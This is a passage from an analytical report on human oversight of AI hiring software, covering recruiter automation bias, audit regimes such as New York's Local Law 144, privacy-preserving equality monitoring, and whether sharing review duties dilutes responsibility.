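| Who chose the candidates | Women's selection rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The software alone | 0.699 |
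| Recruiters who skipped its list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who examined its list, all contacts | 0.854 |
| The same recruiters, contacts from the list | 0.791 |
| The same recruiters, contacts from their own later searches | 0.876 |

Recruiters who picked contacts from the software's list chose a group less skewed towards men than the list itself, which is evidence that people do not always copy a machine's bias. They only partly corrected the skew, since their contacts were still more skewed towards men than those other recruiters found unaided.

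The claim that people and software together beat people alone is less secure. Recruiters chose whether to open the list for each vacancy, often based on the job's difficulty and industry. The software's own ratio was 0.710 for the vacancies where they opened it and 0.699 for all vacancies, so it must have been roughly 0.68 where they didn't. The skipped vacancies were probably harder to fill evenly, whether a person or the software searched. The paper also reports the combination's advantage as 0.063, but its averages, 0.854 and 0.813, differ by only 0.041.

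It is also unclear what the recruiters were correcting. Jobindex hides applicants' names, photos, dates of birth and gender from them, so they could not simply add more women. The researchers suspect that the software learned its preference for men from a time when recruiters could still see photos and names. If so, hiding this information may account for part of the improvement, and an employer that shows reviewers applicants' names should not expect the same result.

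Some occupations differed greatly from the averages. Women's relative rate was 0.37 in telecommunications and 1.39 in executive management. The study also counts contacts, not hires, and does not account for how well each person suited the job. It shows that recruiters reduced one disparity, but not that they found the candidates whom the software had ranked too low.

The most relevant experiment on accuracy is an older one by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, cited in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*. He gave recruiters AI of different quality and found that some were "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from the lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with the better AI. The likely explanation is that people stop checking software that is usually right. A vendor that fixes most of a system's errors may therefore make the rest harder for reviewers to catch.

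The large experiment by Jabarian and Henkel also took place during real hiring, but it compared AI interviewers with human ones, so it can't show whether a recruiter would have caught a bad transcript or a wrong score.

### Which measures have helped, and by how much

Wilson and colleagues tested something close to the bias training many employers already give. Participants took an implicit association test, which measures how readily people link race with status by having them sort words and pictures quickly. Half took it before screening the CVs and the rest afterwards. Those who took it first chose Black or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs about 13 percentage points more often.

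HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* overstated this as a 13% drop in bias. The order of the tasks made a significant difference overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. In the comparison of white and Asian candidates, the main change was that participants chose Asian men less often for low-paid jobs. That is less stereotyped, but it doesn't help an Asian applicant who wants one of those jobs. Participants' test scores didn't predict their choices, so a simple reminder about stereotypes might work as well as the test. Participants weren't tested again a month later, by which time the effect may have worn off.

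The Commission's evidence suggests that warnings have little effect. Professionals who were told that their generic model could lead them to discriminate followed it as often as others followed the fair model. The warning may still have had some effect, because the experiment had no group that used the generic model without it for comparison. Even so, a vendor shouldn't assume that a similar notice on its results screen is enough to deal with automation bias.

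The same experiment can't show whether explanations help, because every participant who had a model also received explanations. Wilson and colleagues cite mixed results from other fields. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when the task was difficult, and their effect depended largely on the kind of explanation. For the retail chain, an explanation of a low score would be useful if it listed the jobs the parser had found, because the recruiter could compare them with the CV.

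Asking people to judge before they see the score has better support, though not from research on hiring. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of slowing people down in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants chose healthier replacements for ingredients in meals, helped by an AI that was sometimes wrong. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but participants liked them least. Recruiters might dislike them too, and judging first would require them to read every file properly before the software could save them any time.

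The Jobindex recruiters worked in the opposite order and saw the software's list first. Their own searches afterwards were nevertheless more balanced than those of recruiters who had skipped the list. The vacancies differed, so this doesn't refute the case for judging candidates before seeing the list. But it suggests that seeing the software's choices need not spoil recruiters' judgement, at least if they then have to do their own search rather than just confirm a list.

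More time probably helps too, but the size of the effect is unknown. When Jobindex recruiters used the software's list, women's relative rate was 0.734 among the people whose entries they saw, 0.783 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.854 among those they contacted. The researchers think closer attention produced the fairer results. They also suggest that busy months, when managers tell recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy, explain some of the fluctuation. However, recruiters choose which CVs to open, so these figures don't show what effect an extra minute per file would have.

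Choosing a different recruiter would have made little difference there, as only 2.7% of the variation in fairness was between recruiters. Improving the software looks more promising. With unbiased recommendations, the American participants chose white and other candidates about equally often, and the Commission's fair model reduced gender bias among professionals. This supports Green's view that an institution should first ask whether the tool is good enough. But fixing the tool doesn't always remove bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* cites a study by Peng and colleagues in which people chose from lists with equal numbers of men and women, and gender bias fell in some occupations but persisted in others.

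### Why a recruiter with a quota may behave differently

The American participants received $8.65 for about 25 minutes, whatever they chose, and nobody got or lost a job as a result. A recruiter may have to explain a bad hire to the manager who works with that person. This could make her more careful than the participants were, or more willing to follow the software, because "the system ranked him first" is an easy defence.

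The retail chain's recruiter also has a heavier workload than the study's participants. The researchers allowed about one minute for each qualified CV to match real screening, but participants finished after four scenarios. The recruiter has 200 CVs and a Friday deadline. She has to stop and record her reasons each time she overrules a score, while agreeing takes one click. Green made a similar point about the people who review decisions to ban Gmail accounts, who have many cases to get through on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

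Recruiters use the same system for months and can learn where it goes wrong, whereas a laboratory participant who uses it only three times cannot. At Jobindex, recruiters who used the list contacted a more balanced mix of candidates as the 27 months went on, although nobody retrained the model. The researchers suggest that recruiters gradually learned the model's strengths and weaknesses.

Professional experience made no detectable difference in the American experiment, and in Dell'Acqua's it seemed to make recruiters less attentive to good software. Laboratory results are therefore a reason to doubt an untested review procedure, but they don't measure how many errors a particular employer's recruiters will miss.

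### A trial with planted errors

A randomised trial inside real hiring could answer most of this. Several employers would randomly assign their recruiters to one of four review designs. One group would see the score from the start, as most recruiters do now. A second would have to record a judgement before seeing the score, and a third would train on past failures before seeing it. A fourth would work without a score, to show whether the software improved decisions. Every group should have the same time per file, and researchers could test extra time separately.

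The researchers would plant errors, such as a parser's record that omits five years of work from an invented CV. The applicants would be invented so that no real person loses a job because of the experiment. The errors should be rare, perhaps one file in 20, because recruiters who expect frequent errors will be unusually watchful. Some invented files should contain no error, so that a recruiter who overrules everything doesn't get a perfect result.

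The size of such a trial is manageable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many planted errors:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that two groups catch. If one catches 40% and the other 55%, n is about 170. But some recruiters are more careful than others, so 20 errors seen by one person carry less information than 20 seen by different people. With a modest correlation of 0.1 within each recruiter's results, n rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, to about 490. At 20 errors per recruiter, that requires 25 recruiters per group, or 100 in all. Each would review 400 files, which takes about 33 hours at five minutes per file and could be spread over several weeks.

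The researchers would count the errors that recruiters noticed, and record whether the recruiters then overruled the score and how often they overruled a correct one. They would use the real files, about 9,500 in each group, to measure how the impact ratio changed. That is enough files to distinguish a ratio of 0.75 from 0.85, but not to detect small changes. The employers could also invite a small random sample of rejected applicants to interview, to learn whether the recruiters had rejected good people.

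Employers would have to tell recruiters beforehand that some files are tests, and promise not to use the results to discipline anyone. In Germany they would probably also need the works council's agreement. Access to real hiring data may be the larger obstacle. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author of the American experiment, told HCAMag that obtaining it is "almost impossible" because it is so sensitive. The Jobindex researchers got access because one of them works for the company and its data protection officer approved the analysis.

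## Whether oversight has to be continuous

A trial with planted errors would measure how well an employer's recruiters check one version of a system. Six months later, the vendor may have replaced the model and different people may be applying. Supporters of continuous oversight conclude that employers have to monitor an AI hiring system for as long as they use it. Others would rather have an independent auditor examine the system thoroughly at fixed intervals, such as once a year.

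"Continuous" oversight can mean that a recruiter reads files every day or that an analyst regularly compares results between groups. An employer that relies only on daily file review can miss a large disparity between groups for years.

### How results change after an employer approves a system

Engineers call a change in a system's results over time "drift." The retail chain could cause it by moving the cut-off, adding a job requirement, or hiring mechanics with a model it had tested on warehouse supervisors. A vendor can cause it with an update, like the one that lowered the scores of applicants with career gaps.

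Results can also drift when nobody has changed the system. Suppose the software passes 40% of applicants without a career gap and 20% of those with one. If 10% of the men and 20% of the women have a gap, 38% of the men and 36% of the women pass, so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.95. The chain then advertises on a website for parents returning to work, and the share of women with a gap rises to 60%. Now only 28% of the women pass, and the ratio falls to 0.74.

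Asia Biega, a computer scientist who worked on FINDHR's tools for tracking fairness over time, calls this kind of problem emergent bias, according to WIDE+'s *Designing a responsible AI assisted hiring pipeline* (2025). She distinguishes it from technical bias, which comes from design choices, and pre-existing bias, which comes from inequalities in the data. A good test before purchase can find those two, but it can't measure the effect of people who haven't applied yet.

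The AI Act partly reflects this argument. Article 72 requires vendors to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. But it doesn't specify how they should design the monitoring (He, Baranowska and colleagues, *Co-designing for Compliance*, 2026), so vendors and employers still have to decide how often to check.

### The case for periodic independent audits

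The chain's analyst works for the HR director who chose the ranking model. If the analyst finds a disparity, she has to tell her own employer that it made a mistake. An outside auditor risks less by reporting it. Audits can also let people compare employers, if they all report the same figures for the same period. A few weeks of an auditor's time will often cost less than a permanent monitoring team, especially for a small employer.

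Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose the analyst tests for a gap between men and women every week at the usual 5% significance level. Even if the system treats both groups alike, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. She could reduce this to about 5% by reacting only to gaps of at least 3.3 standard errors, but she would need more data to detect a real gap.

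An auditor's independence depends on who chooses and pays her. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings, the auditors reported more honestly and the factories polluted less. An employer that hires its own bias auditor is in the same position as the factories that hired their own pollution auditors.

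### Why individual files do not reveal a gap between groups

Suppose the chain's whole hiring process selects 10% of the men and 7.5% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.75. A recruiter who reviews 20 applicants from each group would see, on average, 2 men and 1.5 women selected. Chance can easily hide a difference that small, and in about half of such samples she would see at least as many women selected as men.

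An analyst with the results of 4,000 applicants from each group would expect to find 400 successful men and 300 successful women. To judge whether chance could explain the difference, she divides it by its standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[2p(1 − p) ÷ n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, p is their average and n is the number of applicants in each group. With 4,000 applicants in each group, the gap is about four standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000. With 20 in each group, the gap is only about 0.3 standard errors. The recruiter couldn't make up for this by reading her files more carefully, because they don't contain the evidence.

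The number of applicants also limits how quickly monitoring can detect a gap. By the formula for the planted-error trial, the analyst needs about 2,000 applicants from each group for an 80% chance of detecting this one. The chain gets 1,000 applications a week, half of them from women, so it has enough data after four weeks. An employer with 1,000 applications a year would need four years. It could combine its data with data from the vendor's other customers, but pooled figures can hide what happens at one employer or in one type of job, as they did in the earlier audits of pymetrics.

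### What happened under New York City's annual audits

New York City has tried periodic oversight through Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

A few months later, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the audit results as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 copies of the notice that employers must give applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report.

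The missing reports don't prove that anyone broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said it didn't. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Two employers could use the same model, and one could avoid the audit by giving more weight to its recruiters' opinions, even if the recruiters never caught an error.

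The published audits looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but employers may have been selective about what they published. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners. Wright and colleagues report that auditors said in these interviews that many tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. The law doesn't forbid a low ratio, but a rejected applicant could use a published one in court, so employers have a good reason to hide it.

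In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues reported results that looked worse, from a larger collection of audits. They gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts with the earlier finding less than it seems to, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to count.

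Many of these audits revealed little about how employers used the tools. About 16% of the reports relied on test data instead of real applicants, and in one case the auditor had generated the scores with a random-number function. Audits based on real applicants could combine data from several employers, so an employer could publish an audit that included data on few or none of its own applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that auditors could also leave out certain time periods if they disclosed this. That makes periodic audits less comparable than they are supposed to be.

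For tools that score applicants, auditors had to compare the share of each group that scored above the median, whatever cut-off the employer used. This can make a disparity look much smaller than it is at the cut-off. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and a cut-off passes 10% of the men and 7.5% of the women, about 53% of the men and 47% of the women score above the median. The audit would report a ratio of 0.88, while the ratio at the cut-off is 0.75.

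Applicants' race or sex was also missing for some people in 83% of the audits. To see how much this mattered, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range within which a group's selection rate could lie if everyone with missing data belonged to that group:

selected ÷ (applicants + missing) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing)

At the chain, 300 of 4,000 women were successful. If there were another 500 applicants of unknown gender, the women's success rate could be anywhere from 6.7% to 17.8%, and the impact ratio from 0.67 to 1.78. These limits assume that all 500 were women and that either none or all of them succeeded. Under assumptions this extreme, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data were instead distributed like the rest, 28% could have been.

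The audits were also of little use for detecting drift. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a follow-up in 2024, and some follow-ups seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier reports. Some also replaced the earlier reports at the same web address. Without version numbers, the researchers couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool had.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. His staff re-examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to a comptroller's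 newsletter reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

Complaints could not make up for this. An IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the department had received two complaints and that only 3 of the comptroller's 12 test calls reached the right place. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Their firm conducts the audits the law requires, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

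This evidence counts more against New York's rules than against periodic audits in general. Employers decided whether the law covered them, hired their own auditors and faced almost no checks. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register, version numbers, permanent copies of old reports and figures for the cut-offs employers actually use. They would also require employers to register an audit before using a tool. Audits under such rules might work much better, though an annual audit would still come late for someone rejected in the first month.

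### Why employers often lack the data

Continuous monitoring also fails if nobody knows which group applicants belong to. The chain can ask for gender and age on a monitoring form, but ethnicity and disability are harder to collect. The GDPR treats data on ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and health as special categories, and prohibits companies from processing them unless an exception applies. He and colleagues see explicit consent as the only exception that might fit the monitoring of a system in use. Consent has to be freely given, and an applicant who wants a job may be afraid to refuse the employer's request.

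The AI Act has its own exception for finding and correcting bias, but it covers the datasets that vendors use to train, validate and test a system, not the results of a system in use. The Digital Omnibus was still a proposal when He and colleagues wrote. They read it as extending the exception to employers but still limiting it to those datasets. Employers should check the final wording before relying on either version of the exception.

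UK employers also need a lawful basis for processing applicants' data, and the ICO's *Thinking of using AI to assist recruitment* (2024) advises them to update their assessment of the privacy risks as their use of the data changes. Some tools inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names instead of asking them, which the ICO's auditors criticised as unfair, according to Mondaq's *AI tools in recruitment*. Such guesses are often wrong, and disability can't be inferred from a name at all.

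### FINDHR's Equality Monitoring Protocol

FINDHR's Equality Monitoring Protocol is an attempt to solve this problem by keeping the sensitive data away from the employer. The legal scholar Nina Baranowska led the work on it. According to WIDE+, the project wanted to monitor tools in real use because even well-tested systems can discriminate there. The protocol relies on multiparty computation, a technique that lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Baranowska, He and colleagues turned it into a working procedure with InfoJobs, a Spanish job platform:

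1. The vendor sets up the monitoring system. The employer keeps the applications, scores and hiring outcomes.
2. An independent third party, such as a research centre or a non-profit, asks applicants for their ethnicity, disability status or other characteristics. A code links each answer to an application without revealing the applicant's name.
3. An applicant can decline. The third party then records a dummy value, so the employer never learns who took part.
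4. The third party splits each answer into two numbers that mean nothing separately. It sends one to the employer, keeps the other and deletes the original answer.
5. The employer and the third party periodically run a joint calculation, which gives them only group results, such as selection rates, with margins of error.
6. If a gap exceeds a set threshold, the system issues a warning. The employer reports any risk of discrimination to the vendor, which updates the model if necessary.

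The procedure doesn't fix how often to run the calculation or how large a gap should trigger a warning. On how often to run it, He and colleagues want guidance from regulators. They leave the warning threshold adjustable because EU discrimination law doesn't set a fixed one.

The timing of the request also matters. Their legal argument depends on asking applicants only after they have their results, when refusing can no longer hurt them, but the system in their technical description redirects applicants to the third party as soon as they apply. Asking later makes consent freer but may distort the data. Suppose only about 36% of the chain's rejected women answer, while half of all its other applicants do. The women's selection rate among those who answered would then be 10%, the same as the men's, hiding the disparity.

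He and colleagues discuss statistical corrections for this, which work best if willingness to answer depends on something the employer can observe, such as education. If it depends on ethnicity or disability itself, they suggest reporting a range, though they admit it may be too wide to act on.

### How the calculation hides individual records

Suppose the code is 1 for a disabled applicant and 0 for anyone else. For each applicant, the third party picks a random number, adds it to the code to produce the employer's number, and keeps the negative of the random number.

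| Applicant | Code | Employer's number | Third party's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 53 | −52 |
| B | 0 | 17 | −17 |
| C | 1 | 89 | −88 |
| Total | 2 | 159 | −157 |

The employer can't tell from 53 whether applicant A is disabled, because it doesn't know the random number. But if each side adds up its own column and they combine only the totals, 159 − 157 gives the correct count of two. Real systems use much larger random numbers.

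Selection rates take more work. Inside the protected calculation, the software checks whether each hidden code belongs to the group, leaving out the dummy values, and then counts how many members of the group the employer selected. It can do the same for combinations, such as disabled women, though these groups soon become small.

The protection depends on the employer and the third party not sharing their numbers with each other, because together they could recover every answer. A group result can also identify someone. If the system reports that one disabled person applied and succeeded, and the employer selected only one applicant, the employer knows who that person is. An employer should therefore suppress results for very small groups.

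### What the tests showed and what monitoring costs

The researchers first compared the protected calculation with an ordinary one on invented data for 10 to 10,000 applicants. The results differed by about one billionth on average, so hiding the records had almost no effect on accuracy.

They then ran the system on InfoJobs data from the first half of 2024, which included 1,778,532 applications for 8,429 jobs. It finished in about 46 minutes on a cluster of up to 12 machines, which is fast enough for the daily checks that the dashboard supports.

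The trial did not test the hardest part, which is getting enough applicants to give their ethnicity to an outside organisation. InfoJobs used only age and gender, which some candidates had already provided, and acted as the third party itself. The trial therefore shows only that a large platform can do the calculation. If only a quarter of the chain's 8,000 applicants answered, the gap would fall from four standard errors to two, even if those who answered were representative.

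A data scientist built the system in about five months, with help from colleagues and a product manager. Most of the work went into combining data sources and making the dashboard usable. A real third party would add costs that the trial didn't measure. The expense is large for one employer, but a vendor or job platform could spread it over thousands of customers.

People also found the results hard to interpret. In one example, women made up 39.4% of the applicants for a job, below the platform's average of 43.3% but above the 35.1% for similar jobs. Whether that deserves a warning depends on which figure is used for comparison, and because thresholds were hard to set, the system was of limited immediate use for automatic alerts. REC, a UK trade body for recruiters, advises employers to agree in advance on acceptable limits for disparities between groups, which at least stops a manager from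 choosing a limit after seeing the result.

### Choosing intervals and triggers

Proposed intervals range from the daily checks that the InfoJobs dashboard allows to the two-yearly evaluations in the Platform Work Directive, with the ICO's monthly reviews, Sharma and Molamohammadi's quarterly audits and New York's annual ones in between. The difference matters most for serious faults. A fault that starts on a random date lasts, on average, for half the interval before the next check. The chain's bad update led to 38 wrongful rejections a week, so the average harm would be:

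| Interval between checks | Average wait | Wrongful rejections before the check |
|---|---|---|
| One week | Half a week | 19 |
| One month | About 2 weeks | About 80 |
| Three months | 6.5 weeks | About 250 |
| One year | 26 weeks | About 990 |

The table assumes that the next check finds the fault. That is realistic for the update, which had a large effect on people with career gaps. The smaller difference between 10% and 7.5% takes about four weeks of data to detect, so a check of one week's results would usually miss it. The analyst could instead do a monthly check of all results since the last change to the system.

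Some events justify a check of their own, whatever the calendar says.

| Trigger | What to check | What would justify the extra check |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor update | Run the same CVs through the old and new versions before switching | Earlier updates changed who passed |
| A new job type | Test the criteria and compare groups within that job | Disparities differ between the employer's jobs |
| A shift in applicants | Compare the new applicants' ages, career gaps and other characteristics with those at the last audit | Impact ratios moved when the mix of applicants changed |
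| A new cut-off | Recalculate the impact ratio from past scores before changing it | Small changes to the cut-off had large effects on the ratio |

Unlike a regular check of past results, a check before an update goes live can prevent the harm altogether. But it works only if the employer knows about the update, and the employer may not notice when another company changes the language model that the software uses. The chain could detect such changes by scoring the same 200 invented CVs every week. A sudden change in their scores would show that the software had changed, and the test wouldn't require anyone's sensitive data.

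Neither the New York audits nor the InfoJobs trial measured how often hiring systems drift, so they don't show which interval between checks is best. An employer with good logs could use them to find out. The chain's analyst could go through two years of applications, mark every update, new job type and change of cut-off, and work out when weekly, monthly and yearly checks would have found each disparity. If most disparities followed a known event, checks triggered by such events and an annual audit would probably be enough. If disparities often appeared without warning, the chain would need regular monitoring as well. If the results hardly changed, it would do better to spend the money on a more thorough outside audit.

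The harm a mistake causes also matters. If a monthly comparison takes the analyst four hours, that is 48 hours a year. If one fault as bad as the update happened each year, the monthly comparisons would prevent about 900 more wrongful rejections than an annual audit. An outside auditor would still be useful, because she could check whether the HR director had acted on the analyst's warnings.

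## Whether sharing responsibility dilutes it

The retail chain now has a recruiter who samples rejections, an analyst who compares groups, a compliance officer and perhaps an outside auditor. Critics think each of these people will do less because the others are there. The recruiter skims the dates on a CV, assuming the analyst will notice a faulty parser. The analyst puts off her monthly comparison because the auditor is coming in the spring, and the auditor accepts records on the assumption that the compliance officer has checked them. The chain then pays for several checks that together may catch fewer errors than one careful check would. When a rejected applicant complains, each of them can truthfully say that someone else should also have caught the error.

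People tend to do less when others share a duty, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated it in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students talking over an intercom heard what seemed to be another participant having a seizure, though the voice was a recording. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the voice cut out. The share fell to 62% when they thought one other person was listening, and to 31% when they thought four others were.

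The same figures are less alarming for the person in trouble. If two listeners each have a 62% chance of helping, independently of each other, at least one will help 86% of the time. With five listeners at 31%, the figure is 84%. Each individual was much less likely to help, but the group as a whole would have been about as likely to help as one person alone.

### Two overseers in the hiring template

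When Gaube and colleagues filled in their own template for the automated video interview, they wrote down each role and the points at which someone should act. They then saw that two of the overseers might each leave the work to the other, and concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions and accountability. They don't say which two overseers they mean, and at least two pairs among the template's three oversight roles fit the description. The completed template doesn't mention the risk.

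Sharing responsibility between a hiring manager and compliance officers could dilute it. The hiring manager has to make sure that hiring meets legal standards such as non-discrimination, while the compliance officers judge whether the problems that others report are fairness issues. A hiring manager in a hurry could assume that discrimination is the compliance officers' job, while they wait for her to report problems.

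The technician and the compliance officers can each stop the software that rates applicants. If the technician sees an alarming figure, she can send a warning and leave the decision to the compliance officers, who may assume from the warning that she is dealing with the problem. Under the template, overseers document their work by reporting to one another, so a warning that nobody acts on would still count as documentation.

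In their air traffic example, Gaube and colleagues list unclear responsibilities between controllers and their supervisors as a reason oversight may fail. But air traffic systems log everything controllers do, including what they say to pilots and supervisors, so investigators can establish who knew what. The hiring template includes no comparable log.

### Experiments on people who check the same thing

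Airlines put two pilots in a cockpit partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether two-person crews resist automation bias better than people working alone. Both groups were equally likely to overlook a problem that the automation had failed to flag, and equally likely to follow an automated instruction that other information contradicted. Training about automation bias reduced the second kind of error but not the first.

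Both errors can happen at the chain. A recruiter follows the software against the evidence if she rejects someone who scored 64 even though the CV in front of her shows eight years' experience. She overlooks an unflagged problem if she never opens the CV because nothing warned her that the parser had dropped a job. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that a second recruiter would help with either error. But recruiting leaves more time for thought than flying does, and an employer can give two recruiters different information, whereas a crew shares one set of instruments.

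Pairs may fail to help because the partners make the same mistakes or because each of them tries less hard. Dietlind Cymek found evidence of reduced effort in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Participants cross-checked an automated system, alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's result to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even the pair's combined result was no better than one person's. When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, however, each did about as well as someone working alone, and the pair together did better than one person. An earlier experiment from the Technical University of Berlin, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that expecting such feedback reduced the effect.

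Recruiters fit checking around other work, and one recruiter often checks after another. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people inspected chemical products in turn. The second inspectors, who could see that the first made hardly any mistakes, checked less often over time and missed more defects than people who inspected alone. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997) had proposed a similar mechanism, in which a person's effort depends on how reliable she thinks the rest of the system is.

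A recruiter who checks the output of good software is in much the same position as the second inspector. Cymek and colleagues replaced the first inspector with a robot and had 42 students look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and the others received images on which the robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the session and then missed five. Students who worked with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for those who worked alone.

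The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much of each image they examined, how long they took or how responsible they felt. The students with the robot seem to have looked without paying full attention. An employer that judges recruiters' care by how long they spend on each file could therefore miss the same lapse.

The result is fragile because it depends on five defects per person, and the test statistic (z = −1.83) would not be significant in a two-sided test. The second check also still caught defects the robot missed. In the last block of 24 defects, the robot found 19 and its partner found another 3.3 on average, or about 93% together if the students left the robot's correct marks alone. Students working without the robot found about 80% of all defects over the session.

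Losses might be larger in real recruitment, where a lot of CV screening is done in long, routine shifts with little feedback. Robohub's *do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* reports that Linda Onnasch, who co-authored the experiment, thinks motivation tends to fall much further under those conditions. Cymek said researchers still need to test this in real workplaces with skilled workers.

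Adding vendors and outside advisers to a supervisory team may also lead its members to put in less effort, because the team becomes larger and more dispersed. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* summarises an experiment by Alnuaimi and colleagues in which 140 people in 32 teams brainstormed using shared software. People loafed more in larger and more dispersed teams, partly because responsibility was diffused and they tended to blame others. This finding may not fully apply to hiring oversight, since everyone in a brainstorm does the same task, while an analyst and a recruiter do different ones.

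More recent research has examined people who share control with software. *Don't blame me* (2026) starts from the dilemma that restricting an overseer's options may make her decisions safer but may also remove the genuine responsibility that was the reason for involving her. In the experiment, a simulated AI system that was always right either offered participants six possible actions or greyed out all but four, two or one of them as unsafe. The chain would face this dilemma if its recruiter could choose only from options the software had approved. The experiment doesn't show whether two human reviewers would rely on each other.

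None of these experiments involved recruiters reviewing real applicants. Evidence for double-checking is limited in other fields too. Watson and Sides note in *Check Mate* that high-hazard industries trust two-person and independent checks despite a lack of evidence that they work.

### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose one recruiter catches 60% of the system's wrongful rejections. The chain adds a second who is equally good, works independently and can reverse a rejection on her own. Together they catch:

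1 − (1 − 0.6)² = 0.84

If each of them relaxes and catches only a share q, the pair still does better than one attentive recruiter as long as:

1 − (1 − q)² > 0.6, or q > 1 − √0.4 ≈ 0.37

Each recruiter's detection rate could therefore fall from 60% to about 37% before one recruiter working alone at 60% would do better than the pair. A 25% loss, as in Cymek's experiment, would reduce each recruiter's rate to 45% and leave the pair's combined rate at 70%.

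Yet Cymek's pairs had no advantage over individuals, possibly because partners tended to miss the same failures. Suppose that 30% of the errors at the chain are invisible to both recruiters because their screens show only the parsed record. A recruiter who catches 60% of all errors is then catching about 86% of the visible ones, so a colleague could catch at most another 10% of the total.

| Share of all errors caught | No shared blind spot | 30% of errors invisible to both |
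|---|---|---|
| One recruiter | 60% | 60% |
| Two recruiters at full effort | 84% | 69% |
| Two recruiters who each catch a quarter fewer | 70% | 61% |
| Level below which two relaxed recruiters do worse than one | 37% each | 44% each |

A moderate loss of effort and a moderate blind spot together remove almost all the benefit of a second recruiter, so the employer pays two people to do about as well as one. Showing both recruiters the original CV would help more than hiring a third.

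A second recruiter also makes her own mistakes. If each recruiter wrongly reverses 10% of the correct rejections, a pair in which either can act alone reverses 19% of them. Requiring both to agree would cut this to 1%, but the pair would then catch only 36% of the errors. All these rates are invented. An employer could estimate its own by giving the same planted errors to two recruiters and counting how often both miss them.

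### Dividing a duty without dividing the blame

The experiments measure how people behave when they share a duty, so they don't settle whether sharing it also makes people less to blame if something goes wrong. Philosophers distinguish forward-looking responsibility, the job of bringing something about, from backward-looking responsibility, which is being open to blame or having to answer for what happened. An employer can divide a job, for instance by giving two recruiters 100 files each.

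Michael Zimmerman argued in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985) that having partners in a wrong need not make anyone less responsible for it. If both recruiters open the same file, notice the missing years and let the rejection go because it is late on Friday, each may be fully to blame. The HR director can also be accountable for the whole process, even if six people carry it out.

But the way an employer divides the work affects what each person should have noticed. If the HR director told one recruiter to check qualifications and the other to check work permits, and asked nobody to compare dates, both recruiters have a fair excuse for missing the career break, and the blame falls mainly on the director. If she told both to compare dates, neither can excuse herself by saying she relied on the other. The philosophical reply to the critics therefore depends on a clear record of who had to do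 what.

Philosophers have not fully worked out whether sharing responsibility for AI oversight dilutes it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) covers only one person supervising AI agents. Its system of controls could accommodate several supervisors, but its analysis of responsibility would need further work to apply to them or to an institution acting as supervisor.

### Whether a team can itself be responsible

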